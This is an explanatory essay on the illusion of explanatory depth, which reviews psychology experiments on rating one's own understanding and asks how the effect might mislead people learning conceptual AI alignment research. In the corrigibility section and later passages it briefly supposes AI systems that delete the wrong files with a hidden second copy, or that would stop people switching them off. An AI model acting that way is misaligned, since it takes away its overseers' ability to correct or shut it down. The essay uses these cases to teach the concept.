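# The illusion of explanatory depth in learning conceptual AI alignment research

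## What is the illusion of explanatory depth, and why might it mislead people learning alignment research?

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand the workings of something, such as a flush toilet. The illusion is revealed when they try to explain those workings step by step and then rate their understanding lower than they did before.

Nearly everyone can use a toilet, and the first steps in explaining how it works are easy. Illumin, a magazine at the University of Southern California, describes them: pressing the lever pulls up a chain inside the tank, the chain opens a valve, and about 1.6 gallons of water rush into the bowl. But these steps don't explain why the bowl empties after a flush when water sits in it between flushes without draining. The explanation also needs a siphon. According to How Everything Works' *How does a toilet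 work?*, the pipe behind the bowl rises out of sight before it descends to the sewer, and water normally fills only part of the rise. The siphon starts to empty the bowl only when a flush floods the pipe. People can use a toilet for decades without thinking about the shape of that pipe.

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion in 2002. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which people rate how well they understand something such as a zipper, write down how it works, and then rate their understanding again, usually lower. According to the paper, some knowledge seems immune, such as knowledge of the world's capital cities, which is why psychologists distinguish the illusion from general overconfidence.

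People learning conceptual alignment research may have the same trouble with ideas. They read about agency or corrigibility, the arguments seem to make sense, and they come away with false clarity, the feeling that they understand a concept when they cannot yet say how it works or what follows from it.

### Conceptual alignment research and two of its terms

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, including systems far more capable than their makers. Conceptual alignment research tries to clarify that problem and its terms, mainly through argument and definition. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, Adam Shimi (2021) contrasted it with applied work, which tests ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields such as deep learning. His examples of conceptual research include studying deception and power-seeking,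 and looking for solutions to the problems this work finds. He was classifying research rather than researchers, since one person can do both kinds.

Agency is whatever makes a system one that acts towards goals. A dog that wants its dinner and finds the kitchen door shut will go round through the garden, and most people would readily call the dog an agent. A river blocked by a rockfall also flows around it and reaches the sea, but hardly anyone would call the river an agent. Saying what the dog has and the river lacks is harder than it looks, and researchers have not agreed on a definition of agency. They most often try to define one part of it, goal-directedness, which is the degree to which a system's behavior aims at a goal.

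Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let people correct it, change it or shut it down, and to help them do so. Suppose an AI system is sorting a company's archive and an employee notices that it is deleting the wrong files. A corrigible system stops when she tells it to, leaves her able to stop it again, and tells her that a second copy of it is still deleting files on another server. Definitions differ on whether corrigibility includes telling her about the copy.

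### Deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Shimi describes as pretty much the whole field of alignment around 2014, calls making progress on terms like these "deconfusion". In MIRI's 2018 research update, Nate Soares, then its executive director, defined this as getting to the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One of the topics was agency, specifically in reasoners that have no crisp boundary with their environment, are smaller than it and must reason about themselves. The term is still in use. The *Deconfusion* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this research appears, was last edited in May 2026 and applies the term narrowly to a branch of alignment research and broadly to any subject.

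Soares gives the example of infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. By twenty, he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and other mathematicians had worked hard to develop after 1700. He doesn't think he was smarter than the best mathematicians of 1700, whose thinking about infinity he considers just as confused as his own at ten.

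Soares leaves out the mathematics, which shows what the adult understands and the child doesn't. Cantor said that two infinite collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with nothing left over on either side. If we add eight new objects to the counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8 and each old number $n$ with $n + 8$. Everything has a partner, so adding eight objects has not changed the size. The error in the child's question is the subtraction. Removing all the counting numbers above 8 leaves eight numbers, removing all the even numbers leaves infinitely many, and removing every number leaves none. In each case we take an infinite collection of the same size away from the same starting collection, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer and we can't subtract infinity from both sides.

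Soares concludes that one person can pass deconfusion on to another. That is good news for learners, but he does not discuss the risk that they will pick up the right words without the understanding. A ten-year-old can learn in a minute to say "infinity isn't a number". The sentence is roughly right and lets him answer the awkward question, but he still could not say why the subtraction fails. Something similar could happen with AI risk. Soares recalls that in 1998 serious people said things that now sound confused, such as "we could just unplug it". That assumes the system would let people near the plug, which is the question corrigibility is about. A newcomer today may learn not to say it before being able to explain what is wrong with it.

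For some central words, Soares thought nobody had a better concept yet. If pushed to explain "optimization" (roughly, steering towards outcomes that rank high by some standard) and "aiming" (pointing that process at a chosen task), he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense, and he took this as a sign that he was still confused.

Soares illustrates the difficulty with the phrase "reasoning about the real world". The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo reason only about a board, which is one reason nobody needs to worry about them taking over the world. The phrase could mean that the possibilities a system considers literally include reality itself, but ancient humans reasoned perfectly well without any idea that physical equations describe the universe. It could instead mean that the system builds small internal representations of the whole of reality, but then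 someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's thoughts about a forest full of spirits count as such a representation and a chessboard does not. Soares has no answer, and he suspects that the questions themselves are confused.

This is close to the psychologists' procedure, because in both cases trying to explain something exposes a gap in understanding. But Soares already knew he was confused about "aiming", so he was not under an illusion, and a learner could be in the same position.

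Confusion causes trouble when people don't notice it, and Shimi thinks they usually don't. In a June 2021 essay, the first on LessWrong's list of posts about deconfusion, he wrote that people have at most a nagging feeling that something is off, because anyone who could state the confusion crisply would already have done part of the work of removing it. He also describes people who change the meaning of a concept from one point to the next, without necessarily noticing. Shimi himself read Soares's text on deconfusion several times over a few years and failed to see that it described his own doctoral work.

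### Why the risk could be greater than in engineering

No experiment compares alignment learners with engineers. The claim that the illusion is more dangerous for alignment learners is an inference from findings about people's understanding of household devices, remarks by practitioners and some facts about how the field works.

The illusion of explanatory depth might mislead people learning alignment research mainly because they lack the kind of feedback engineers get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026), an essay on how scientists overrate their own understanding, points out that aircraft makers have equations for airflow and still test their designs in wind tunnels. Even if an engineer is overconfident in her shallow grasp of lift, the test will show that her wing is bad, but no comparable test exposes a wrong definition of agency.

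The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only need to check whether a number went up. In ordinary science and mathematics, they can use experiments and proofs. In conceptual research, they have to rely on "just thinking about it", as they do in philosophy and futurism, where Carlsmith finds humanity's record of consensus and clear progress much weaker. Carlsmith asks whether people could check alignment research produced by AI systems, but it seems reasonable to extend his point to human learners. A learner has the same weak tools, has less practice with them, and is judging her own work.

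In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a commenter objected that conceptual progress matters far more in ordinary science than Carlsmith allows. The commenter had looked up how quickly the body reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters, found very different numbers, and asked readers to imagine a scientist trying to deal with them while refusing to do any conceptual work. Carlsmith granted that scientists have to interpret their tests, but said they have rich empirical feedback to check their interpretations against. That reply seems right to a point, and it makes the contrast with engineering a matter of degree.

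Failing to explain an idea does not prove that the idea is empty, either. Soares cites Michael Faraday, whose intuition led him to many discoveries about electromagnetism. Faraday could convey that intuition only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, until James Clerk Maxwell put it into equations. But Faraday could test his hunches with coils and magnets, while someone with a hunch about corrigibility mostly has to test it by discussing it with other people.

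Under Shimi's 2021 post on conceptual and applied research, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked what Shimi meant by "formalizing all of philosophy", a project that Shimi had said most of the field no longer believed in. Shimi admitted to hyperbole. When he then said that MIRI's older work had seemed to be about building a "perfectly rational AGI" (artificial general intelligence), Bensinger replied that he didn't know what that meant. Shimi got these questions because he had posted something, whereas people who only read the forums get none. He described the newcomers of that time as a trickle of people who had struggled with the Alignment Forum for long enough.

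Someone puzzled by a toilet can look up how the siphon works, but a learner in alignment also has no answer key. Shimi separates puzzlement that a good textbook and some study will cure from the confusion that deconfusion is meant for, where the field itself lacks a clear account. It is hard for someone who feels lost about agency to tell whether they have missed an argument that others understand or reached a point where the others are lost too.

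The vocabulary of alignment research may also mislead learners. People often think they understand the mechanism of a familiar thing much better than they do, according to the summary of the psychology in *Too humble for words* (2023). "Agent", "goal", "aim" and "correct" are all familiar words. People meeting the machine-learning term "Markov random field" for the first time are unlikely to assume they already know what it means. "Corrigibility" is also a rare word, but the usual definitions explain it with "correct", "let" and "help". Familiar words may cause the same overconfidence as familiar devices, but this is a guess.

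*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that the illusion could arise when people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behavior. For example, someone who asks "how does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a learner can know how to use "corrigibility" in a sentence, which papers to mention alongside it, and which proposals to criticize for lacking it. That would probably be enough to get through a whole reading group without understanding the concept.

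Other people may well reward someone for seeming to understand. Shiffrin and colleagues write that the incentives of science encourage scientists to pretend to understand more than they do, because reviewers and editors prefer strong conclusions. Conceptual alignment research often has no reviewers. Shimi noted in 2021 that machine-learning conferences and journals almost never published it, apart from some workshops. Forum readers respond with votes and comments instead. It is an open question whether their votes favor fluent posts over clear ones, but a newcomer who uses the vocabulary well will sound like they belong, and readers who are unsure of the concept themselves can hardly object.

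### Whether anyone has measured it

No published study appears to have measured the illusion in people learning alignment research. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, how familiar they were with various terms. 47% said they knew the alignment problem "well" or "fairly well". Most were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence (the idea that systems with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as resources) and with scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check). These answers are equivalent to only the first rating in the zipper experiment, because the survey did not ask the experts to explain the alignment problem and then rate themselves again.

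In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the illusion among non-technical users of explainable AI, systems that explain a model's individual predictions. Those users were trying to work out how a particular model behaves, which is more like understanding how a zipper works than understanding the concept of agency.

A direct test would not be hard to set up. Students on an introductory alignment course could rate their understanding of corrigibility, write down how it works, and rate themselves again. A second group would rate themselves twice without explaining anything, because Meyers and colleagues warn that second ratings may be lower even without an explanation. Judging the written explanations would be harder. Graders can check an explanation of a zipper against a real zipper, but two alignment researchers might disagree about the correct explanation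 of corrigibility.

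## How was the illusion measured, and what causes it?

Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 procedure is longer than the before-and-after ratings of the zipper experiment. Participants first learn what the numbers on the rating scale mean. Then, for each device they explain, they rate their understanding five times.

The scale runs from 1 to 7. Wilson's Lehigh University manuscript, *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes training in which participants read about a crossbow and see illustrated examples of explanations worth a 1, a 4 and a 7. Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* describes a 7 as having something like a complete blueprint in one's head and a 1 as having only a vague image.

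Participants then rate their understanding of 48 items, including can openers and zippers, according to the summary in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Next, the experimenters ask them to write down how four of the items work, including every step and how it causes the one after. Wilson, who based her materials on the originals, told her participants to "try to tell as complete a story as you can, with no gaps".

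Most people can write that a zipper's slider brings two rows of teeth together. It is harder to explain why the teeth stay together after the slider has passed. Writing that "the teeth lock together" names the result without explaining it. Each tooth has a bump on one side and a hollow on the other. The slider bends the rows as it joins them, which spreads the teeth just enough for the teeth of the other row to fit between them. Behind the slider, the rows straighten and the gaps close, trapping each bump in a hollow. When the slider moves back, a wedge inside it pushes the rows apart.

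After writing, she rates her understanding of the zipper again. Then she gets a diagnostic question, which she can answer only if she knows the critical part of the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, followed the procedure with students at Binghamton University and asked them how pulling the handle of a manual air pump gets air into the chamber. The correct answer is that pulling the handle enlarges the space inside, which lowers the pressure there, so the higher pressure outside pushes air in. Answering "the pump sucks it in" is not enough. After the diagnostic question, the participant rates her understanding a third time. She then reads a short expert explanation and gives two more ratings, one for how well she understood the device before reading the explanation and one for how well she understands it now.

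The diagnostic question and the expert's text give participants something to compare their understanding against, but the ratings are still self-assessments. The shorter version that later became standard stops at the second rating, before either step.

### Devices compared with facts, recipes and film plots

To check whether the illusion was more than general overconfidence, Rozenblit and Keil repeated the experiment with facts (national capitals), procedures (how to cook pasta) and narratives (the plots of films). According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, the overrating disappeared for procedures and was much smaller for facts and narratives than for devices. Wilson reports that people's first ratings were about as high for these kinds of knowledge as for devices, so a higher starting point doesn't explain why the ratings for devices fell further.

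The comparison suggests that people overrate their understanding of how helicopters work more than their knowledge of capitals. A teacher who lowered every self-rating by the same amount would then underrate what people know about capitals and still overrate what they know about helicopters. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003), a review of this research, traces the illusion to features of explanatory understanding that other kinds of knowledge lack.

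Children show the same pattern. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, ran two studies with 48 children each from kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. The children overrated their understanding of devices but not of procedures. Mills and Keil also asked adults to rate the children's explanations, which gave a measure independent of the children's own ratings.

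### Why people might overrate their explanations

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes. One is that people mistake what they can see for what they know. Anyone sitting at a piano can see the keys and hear the notes, and can feel that the connection between them is obvious. But the connection depends on a hammer hidden inside the case. The key throws the hammer at the string and lets go of it just before it hits, so that the hammer can bounce back and leave the string free to ring. People can easily overlook the hammer if they have never seen it.

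People may also mistake one level of explanation for a deeper one. "A speedometer measures how fast the wheels turn" is a true explanation, and giving it feels like understanding, but it leaves out how a turning wheel moves a needle. In older cars, a cable from the gearbox spins a magnet inside a metal cup. The moving magnet drags the cup round against a spring, and the needle is attached to the cup. A driver who knows only the first explanation may not notice that there is a deeper one.

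This also means that explanations have no clear end, so people can easily believe that theirs are complete. Someone who wants to know the capital of Canada is finished when she remembers "Ottawa", and if she can't remember it, she knows that too. But the explanation of the speedometer could stop at the magnet, or go on to why a moving magnet drags on metal that it doesn't attract, and from there to electrons.

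Finally, people rarely practice explaining how things work. When they retell a film, their friends tell them if the plot makes no sense, and when they cook pasta, they can taste whether it came out well. But hardly anyone has ever had to explain a zipper, so most people have no failed explanations to remember when an experimenter asks them to rate their understanding.

The last two causes seem likely to affect someone learning alignment research, though this is an inference. For example, when she first writes an explanation of corrigibility, she may say that an AI system defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want, without saying what the system does once it is less uncertain.

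Other psychologists have looked for causes outside the device and the person's experience with it. One proposed cause is that people can't easily separate what they know from what others know. Wilson gives the example that nearly everyone knows humans need oxygen to live, but only a few can say why. She also describes an experiment by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb in which people read about made-up phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding higher if the text said that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the knowledge was easily accessible. Because the phenomena were made up, the higher ratings can only have come from the thought that somebody else understood them. Shiffrin and colleagues expect this cause to grow stronger as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get. They add that people may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because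 they trust the source.

Wanting to seem knowledgeable may also contribute. Meyers and colleagues cite a finding that people overestimate their understanding of inflation more than their understanding of the stock market, apparently because they think inflation is more respectable to know about. They also cite work suggesting that thinking about an object abstractly hides gaps in understanding that thinking about it concretely would reveal. They do not choose between these causes, and several could operate at once.

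### What people think the first question means

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that part of the illusion came from the wording of the question. A student rating how well she "understands" a zipper may be thinking of what it is for and how to use it, both of which she knows well. After trying to explain it, she is thinking about how the teeth work. Her rating would then drop even if she had never overestimated her understanding of the teeth.

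Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this on 83 undergraduates, who rated their understanding of fifteen items and explained two of them, a zipper and a manual air pump. Some students got the original instructions, while others were told to base their first rating on how deeply they understood the physical workings of each device. With the new instructions, ratings fell less between the first rating and the one after the diagnostic question. The difference between the groups was 0.52 standard deviations for the zipper and 0.73 for the pump. They write that the illusion disappeared for the pump.

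They also combined the two devices and found a difference of 0.60. But that analysis appears to count each student's two devices as independent observations, since its error term has more degrees of freedom than there were students. The separate results are safer evidence, though each comes from only about 65 students.

Results from Meyers and colleagues also suggest that the wording of the instructions accounts for some of the illusion, but not all of it. In their first experiment, they simply asked people how well they understood six devices, and the average first rating was 3.99. In their second, they used the same devices but explained that understanding meant being able to say how each step causes the next, and the average first rating was about 3.5. Different people took part in the two experiments, so this is a rough comparison. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*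 also found that people claim less understanding when the question directs them to mechanism. But even with the clearer instructions, people in the second experiment lowered their ratings after trying to explain the devices.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also tried to improve students' explanations. They asked some students to list things that resemble a zipper but lack some crucial feature, and to explain in writing how each was like and unlike a zipper. Psychologists call this relational processing, which means attending to how the parts of a thing act on each other instead of to its surface. The other students described what a zipper looks like.

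The researchers expected the comparisons to deepen the explanations and reduce the drop in ratings. Instead, the drop was 0.61 standard deviations bigger for the zipper, and the difference for the pump was not statistically significant. Students had come up with buttons, Velcro and staples and noted that these all "hold things together", but they seldom said how. Either they learned nothing from the comparisons, or they saw better how much they were leaving out and rated themselves lower. Nobody else graded the explanations, so we can't tell which from this experiment.

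Someone learning about corrigibility could easily do the same thing. She might compare it with obedience and deference, notice that all three involve doing what people want, and feel that she has made progress. The comparison would help only if she then asked what makes a system behave in each of these ways.

### Explaining one thing and doubting another

These experiments are usually interpreted this way: participants try to explain how a zipper works, discover a gap in their knowledge of zippers, and lower their rating of how well they understand them. Meyers and colleagues tested whether discovering a gap in their knowledge of something else would also lower that rating.

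Participants came from the United States and Canada and were recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant rated how well they understood six things, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. The first two experiments used six devices: a zipper, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch. The third used two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic questions (trade with China and legal immigration).

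The second and third experiments added a group that explained nothing. These participants instead retyped a description of a bedroom, shown as an image so that they could not copy and paste it. If people lower their ratings merely because someone asks them twice, this group's ratings should fall as much as those of participants who gave explanations.

| Average ratings in Meyers and colleagues, on a scale of 1 to 7 | First rating | Second rating | Fall |
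|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: the device they explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| Experiment 1: the five other devices | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| Experiment 2: the device they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2: the five other devices | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Experiment 2: typing group, all six | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3: the thing they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| Experiment 3: the five other things | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
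| Experiment 3: typing group, all six | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

People who tried to explain how a zipper works became less sure that they understood helicopters and, in the third experiment, snow as well. Their ratings of how well they understood the other five things fell at least as much as their rating for the thing they had explained. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something else lowers a rating more than explaining the thing itself, because the pattern differed from item to item.

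In the second experiment, the typing group's ratings fell by 0.19 points, about half the fall for the device that people had explained. Explaining could therefore account for the remaining 0.17 points on the seven-point scale. That difference is barely significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.046) and would not have been significant at the usual threshold on a two-tailed test. In the third experiment, the same subtraction leaves 0.06 points. The evidence that explaining lowers people's confidence in other things is stronger than the evidence that it lowers their confidence in the thing they explained.

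Dropout from the experiments could have affected these numbers. In the third experiment, 119 people finished in the explaining group and 145 in the typing group, which suggests that more people gave up when asked to explain something. Those who stayed may have been more reflective, and reflective people are quicker to admit ignorance. Meyers and colleagues reply that the third experiment lost more people than the second but still found smaller effects.

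Oddly, people who explained how a speedometer works in the third experiment rated their understanding of speedometers slightly *higher* afterwards and lowered their ratings for everything else. Those who explained snow showed the same pattern, with higher ratings for snow and lower ratings for the rest. Meyers and colleagues use this to argue that participants weren't just adjusting all six ratings together to please the experimenters. But it also fits poorly with the idea that people fail at one explanation and generalize from the failure, since on average these people don't seem to have felt they had failed.

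Wilson ran a similar test in person with students before she knew of the work by Meyers and colleagues, and analyzed results from 69 of them. Each student rated twelve household devices and explained six. The students re-rated the devices one at a time, whereas Meyers and colleagues had put all the second ratings on one page, which Wilson thinks encourages people to compare items. The average rating for all twelve devices fell from 4.12 to 3.40. Ratings again fell more for the devices that students had not explained, by roughly nine tenths of a point compared with half a point for the explained ones, as implied by her averages.

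Wilson describes this as overgeneralization, but the order of the tasks may have exaggerated it. Students re-rated each explained device right after explaining it, but re-rated the unexplained ones only at the end, after writing all six explanations. If each attempt to explain a device lowered their confidence a little, the devices re-rated last would get the lowest ratings whether or not students had explained them.

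### How long the correction lasts

For her second experiment, Wilson had 133 students do the task twice, seven to ten days apart. In the second session, they rated the devices they had explained slightly higher than at the end of the first, but well below where they had started. Some students had looked up how the devices worked between sessions, so Wilson removed the 90 affected ratings, which came from 22 students.

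She also asked them about six new devices, including a bicycle and a washing machine. At the start of the second session, the average rating was 3.13 for the devices students had explained a week earlier, 3.04 for those they had only rated, and 2.91 for the new ones. These averages did not differ significantly, so after a week, having explained a particular device no longer made a detectable difference to its rating.

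When the students then explained the new devices, their ratings fell only slightly, from 2.91 to 2.82. The first session may have taught them to be more modest about how well they understand machines in general. Or they may have learned only that "understanding" in this laboratory means being able to write out a causal chain. The new devices may also just have been harder, which can't be ruled out because no new group of students rated them for comparison.

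Wilson argues that the lasting correction rules out regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average when people are measured again. Her argument isn't convincing, because if the first ratings were too high by accident, the later ones would also be lower and stay lower. A better reason to dismiss regression is that it affects scores selected for being extreme. These experiments average everyone's ratings, so accidental errors in both directions should cancel out.

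Initial elevation is harder to dismiss. People tend to give higher answers the first time they fill in a subjective scale than later, even if nothing has happened in between. That would also produce a lasting fall in ratings, and Wilson had no group that rated the devices in both sessions without explaining any.

### What a lower rating shows

These results suggest that a lower rating is not reliable evidence that someone has found a particular gap in their understanding. Part of the drop comes from answering the same question twice. Much of the rest seems to be a general loss of confidence that extends to things the person has not tried to explain.

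Some of Wilson's evidence supports the usual reading. Her research assistants counted the causal links (one part doing something to another) in each explanation. In her first experiment, students whose explanations had fewer links lowered their ratings for those devices more, as they should if they were noticing what was missing. The number of links did not predict how far their ratings fell for devices they hadn't explained. But in the larger second experiment, the number of links no longer significantly predicted the fall once the analysis allowed for variation between students. In both experiments, how complete the students thought their explanations were did predict the fall. This shows that the students' two opinions of their own work agreed with each other, but not that either was accurate.

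Meyers and colleagues offer two ways to interpret the spreading. People may hold many separate illusions, and trying to explain one thing exposes all of them at once. Or they may just be overconfident in general, and a hard task reduces that overconfidence. The second interpretation conflicts with Rozenblit and Keil's finding that ratings for procedures don't fall, but people in that experiment re-rated procedures after describing procedures. To separate the two interpretations, researchers would have to ask people to explain a zipper and then re-rate their knowledge of capitals and recipes. If those ratings fell too, the participants would be losing confidence in things they do know. Both papers leave this test for future work.

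In an unpublished manuscript, Scott Roeder and Leif Nelson asked people to explain how to boil an egg, which most people can do. According to Meyers and colleagues, this could lower people's ratings for other things about as much as explaining a hard topic did. If that is right, people can become less sure of themselves without failing at an explanation. Wilson read Roeder's later dissertation on the same question and found the follow-up experiments too poorly reported to settle it.

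The explanations are still useful despite the uncertainty about ratings. A student whose rating of her understanding of corrigibility drops from 5 to 3 might have found a step she can't explain, or she might just feel less clever than before. Asking her which step was missing, and having her also rate her understanding of agency without explaining it, would help distinguish the two.

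## Does the illusion extend to abstract concepts, arguments and experts?

A mentor who asks a student to write down how corrigibility works assumes that a test designed for objects like zippers also works for ideas. Anyone can look at a zipper's teeth, but a learner's knowledge of corrigibility comes mostly from arguments and the words they depend on, such as "agent". Psychologists have tested how well people judge their own arguments and their knowledge of words, and whether education makes them better judges.

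### Arguments for positions people already hold

In *The Illusion of Argument Justification* (2014), Fisher and Keil asked Americans on Mechanical Turk how well they could justify their positions on 20 controversial topics. Participants first practiced using the seven-point scale on other people's arguments, and the researchers excluded those whose ratings were too far from the norm, leaving 95 of 118 people. These participants rated all 20 topics in under two minutes on average, too fast to rehearse an argument for each. They then wrote the best case they could for their position on four topics, such as the existence of God or the legalization of marijuana, and rated their ability to justify that position again after each one. The average rating fell from 4.40 to 3.72.

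Fisher and Keil repeated the experiment with new groups and different tasks. They also asked everyone how strongly they cared about the topics.

| What people rated and then wrote | People | First rating | Second rating | Correlation between caring and first rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for their own position | 95 | 4.40 | 3.72 | 0.45 |
| The same, with other Mechanical Turk workers named as the audience | 85 | 4.08 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
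| Lists of pros and cons | 54 | 3.78 | 2.86 | 0.42 |
| Own position, after a writing task meant to encourage reflection | 47 | 4.36 | 3.76 | 0.63 |
| Own position, after a writing task meant to encourage trust in intuition | 46 | 4.12 | 3.64 | 0.48 |
| Arguments for the opposing position | 68 | 3.78 | 3.06 | 0.15 |
| Own position, after writing arguments for the opposing one | 53 | 4.20 | 3.47 | 0.16 |

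Ratings fell in every group, but no group rated itself twice without writing in between, so some of the fall may come from answering the same question again. In the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, the groups that explained nothing lowered their ratings by less than 0.2 points. If repetition had the same effect here, about half a point of the original fall would remain, which is more than Meyers and colleagues found for devices. This rough comparison gives no reason to think that the illusion is weaker for arguments than for devices.

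Writing the argument out also seems to have only partly corrected the overrating. Fisher and Keil had 27 other people judge 36 of the written arguments, with at least seven judging each one. The judges gave them 3.31 on average, while the writers still gave them 4.03. However, the judges came from the same online pool as the writers, so some probably disagreed with the positions they were judging. Fisher and Keil cite an experiment in which people with strong convictions rated opposing arguments as weaker.

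People who cared more about the topics rated their own ability higher, with a correlation of 0.45. The correlation fell to 0.15 when people rated how well they could argue for the other side, which suggests that it wasn't only due to some people giving high numbers to every question. This could matter in alignment, where many newcomers presumably take up the subject because it worries them.

Fisher and Keil also claim that the people who cared most had the largest illusion, because the judges did not rate their arguments significantly higher than other people's. The evidence for this is weaker, because with only 36 arguments, the data are still compatible with a correlation of about 0.4 between caring and quality, which is nearly as strong as the correlation between caring and self-ratings.

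Writing the opposing case first also weakened the link between how much people cared and their first ratings, but those ratings averaged 4.20, not significantly different from the ratings of people who had written nothing. This fits poorly with Meyers and colleagues' finding that trying to explain one thing lowers people's confidence that they understand other things, since these people had just written four arguments. Perhaps people who argued the other side weakly just concluded that the other side was weak.

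Another experiment seems to contradict the main result. As Fisher and Keil describe it, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found an illusion when people explained how public policies work, but not when they gave reasons for their positions. Fisher and Keil suggest that the topics made the difference. Fernbach's were technical ones with a mechanism to explain, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. People may instead overrate their arguments on familiar topics with no straightforward mechanism, such as abortion. Fisher and Keil did not test this suggestion, and it would be hard to apply to alignment. Corrigibility is at least as unfamiliar to most newcomers as cap-and-trade, but researchers have no agreed mechanism against which to check an explanation of it.

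Even so, a learner in alignment does something very similar to what Fisher and Keil's participants did. She might believe, for example, that a machine built to win at chess would stop people from switching it off. To justify this, she has to account for existing chess programs, which are built to win but do nothing to protect their power supply. She may not have thought about them until she started writing.

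The participants, though, were defending opinions on subjects they had probably heard people argue about for years. A newcomer to alignment may have learned her conclusion last week, along with the only argument she knows for it. That might make her more cautious, or it might make her more confident because she has never heard anyone object.

### Words that people think they can tell apart

Most people know that alligators and crocodiles are different animals and would expect to be able to say how they differ, but many could only mention something about the snout. They have been relying on zoologists to know what distinguishes the two.

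*Overestimation of Knowledge About Word Meanings* (Kominsky and Keil, 2014) found that people overestimate how much they know about what words mean, because they underestimate how much they rely on outside sources to settle exactly what the words refer to. In particular, they think they know more differences between words of similar meaning than they do. The paper calls this the "misplaced meaning" effect. It appeared consistently in children and adults, and was stronger in young children. General overconfidence doesn't explain the effect, because adults judged themselves accurately on another language task. Adults also knew that outside knowledge was available to them, and this awareness may be related to how strong the effect is.

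Nobody has tried this with alignment terms, but "agent" and "optimizer" (roughly, a system that searches for whatever scores highest by some standard) seem likely to produce the same effect. A learner sees both words in the same post, notices that the writer chooses between them, and assumes she could explain the choice.

Suppose someone asks her for the differences. She might start by saying that an agent acts and an optimizer only searches. A program that finds the shortest route for a delivery van would then be an optimizer, because it doesn't drive anything. But its output sends a van across town, so she has to explain why that isn't acting. She might add that an agent has goals while an optimizer has an objective, but this only swaps one word for another. Or she might say that an agent has beliefs about its surroundings, and then remember that the route program has a map. With some work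 she could probably make the first difference hold up, but she had expected to have three.

A learner who can't list all the differences between alligators and crocodiles can safely rely on a zoologist, who can add, for example, that a crocodile's fourth lower tooth stays visible when its mouth is shut. But when the concept is "agent", the learner may be relying on experts who don't have the answer either.

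The people she talks to may not notice the problem. In 2023, Piantadosi, Kidd and two colleagues used people's judgments of similarity and features to estimate how many versions of common concepts exist in the population. They found at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings even for common nouns, yet people tended to believe, wrongly, that others shared their meaning. If this is true of everyday nouns, it is probably true of "agent" too, so the members of a reading group could agree that large language models are not agents while meaning different things by the word.

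Mathematical training should help a newcomer more with terms than with arguments about policy or risk, because mathematicians are used to asking for a definition before they use a term. That habit will help her notice sooner that "agent" lacks a definition, but it could also lead her to accept a precise definition of the wrong thing.

### Understanding and the sense of understanding

In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009), the philosopher of science Petri Ylikoski gives an account of understanding that can help describe what goes wrong in these cases. He follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability rather than an experience. On his account, to understand something is to know what depends on what, and so be able to infer correctly what would happen if something were different. For example, someone who understands a bicycle brake can say what will happen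 if the cable stretches.

People can show this ability by controlling or repairing the thing, by predicting its behavior, or by explaining it. Ylikoski measures depth of understanding by its range, so a mechanic understands a machine better if she can repair more faults or answer more varied questions about it. He doesn't think prediction or control is enough for scientific understanding, because a person may be able to do both without stating the principles, and science requires that somebody state them.

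The sense of understanding is the feeling that one has grasped something. Ylikoski thinks people confuse it with understanding because the two often occur together. But the feeling tends to arrive all at once ("Now I got it!"), whereas understanding comes in degrees and may cover only some aspects of a thing. The feeling can also lead people to overestimate or underestimate how much they understand. In these terms, false clarity is a sense of understanding without the corresponding ability.

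Ylikoski does not want people to ignore the feeling of understanding. Following Keil, he argues that it gives them the confidence to try things and helps them judge when they know enough to stop looking. Understanding anything completely, such as every part of a car before driving it, would take enormous effort, and a rough signal to stop is usually better than none.

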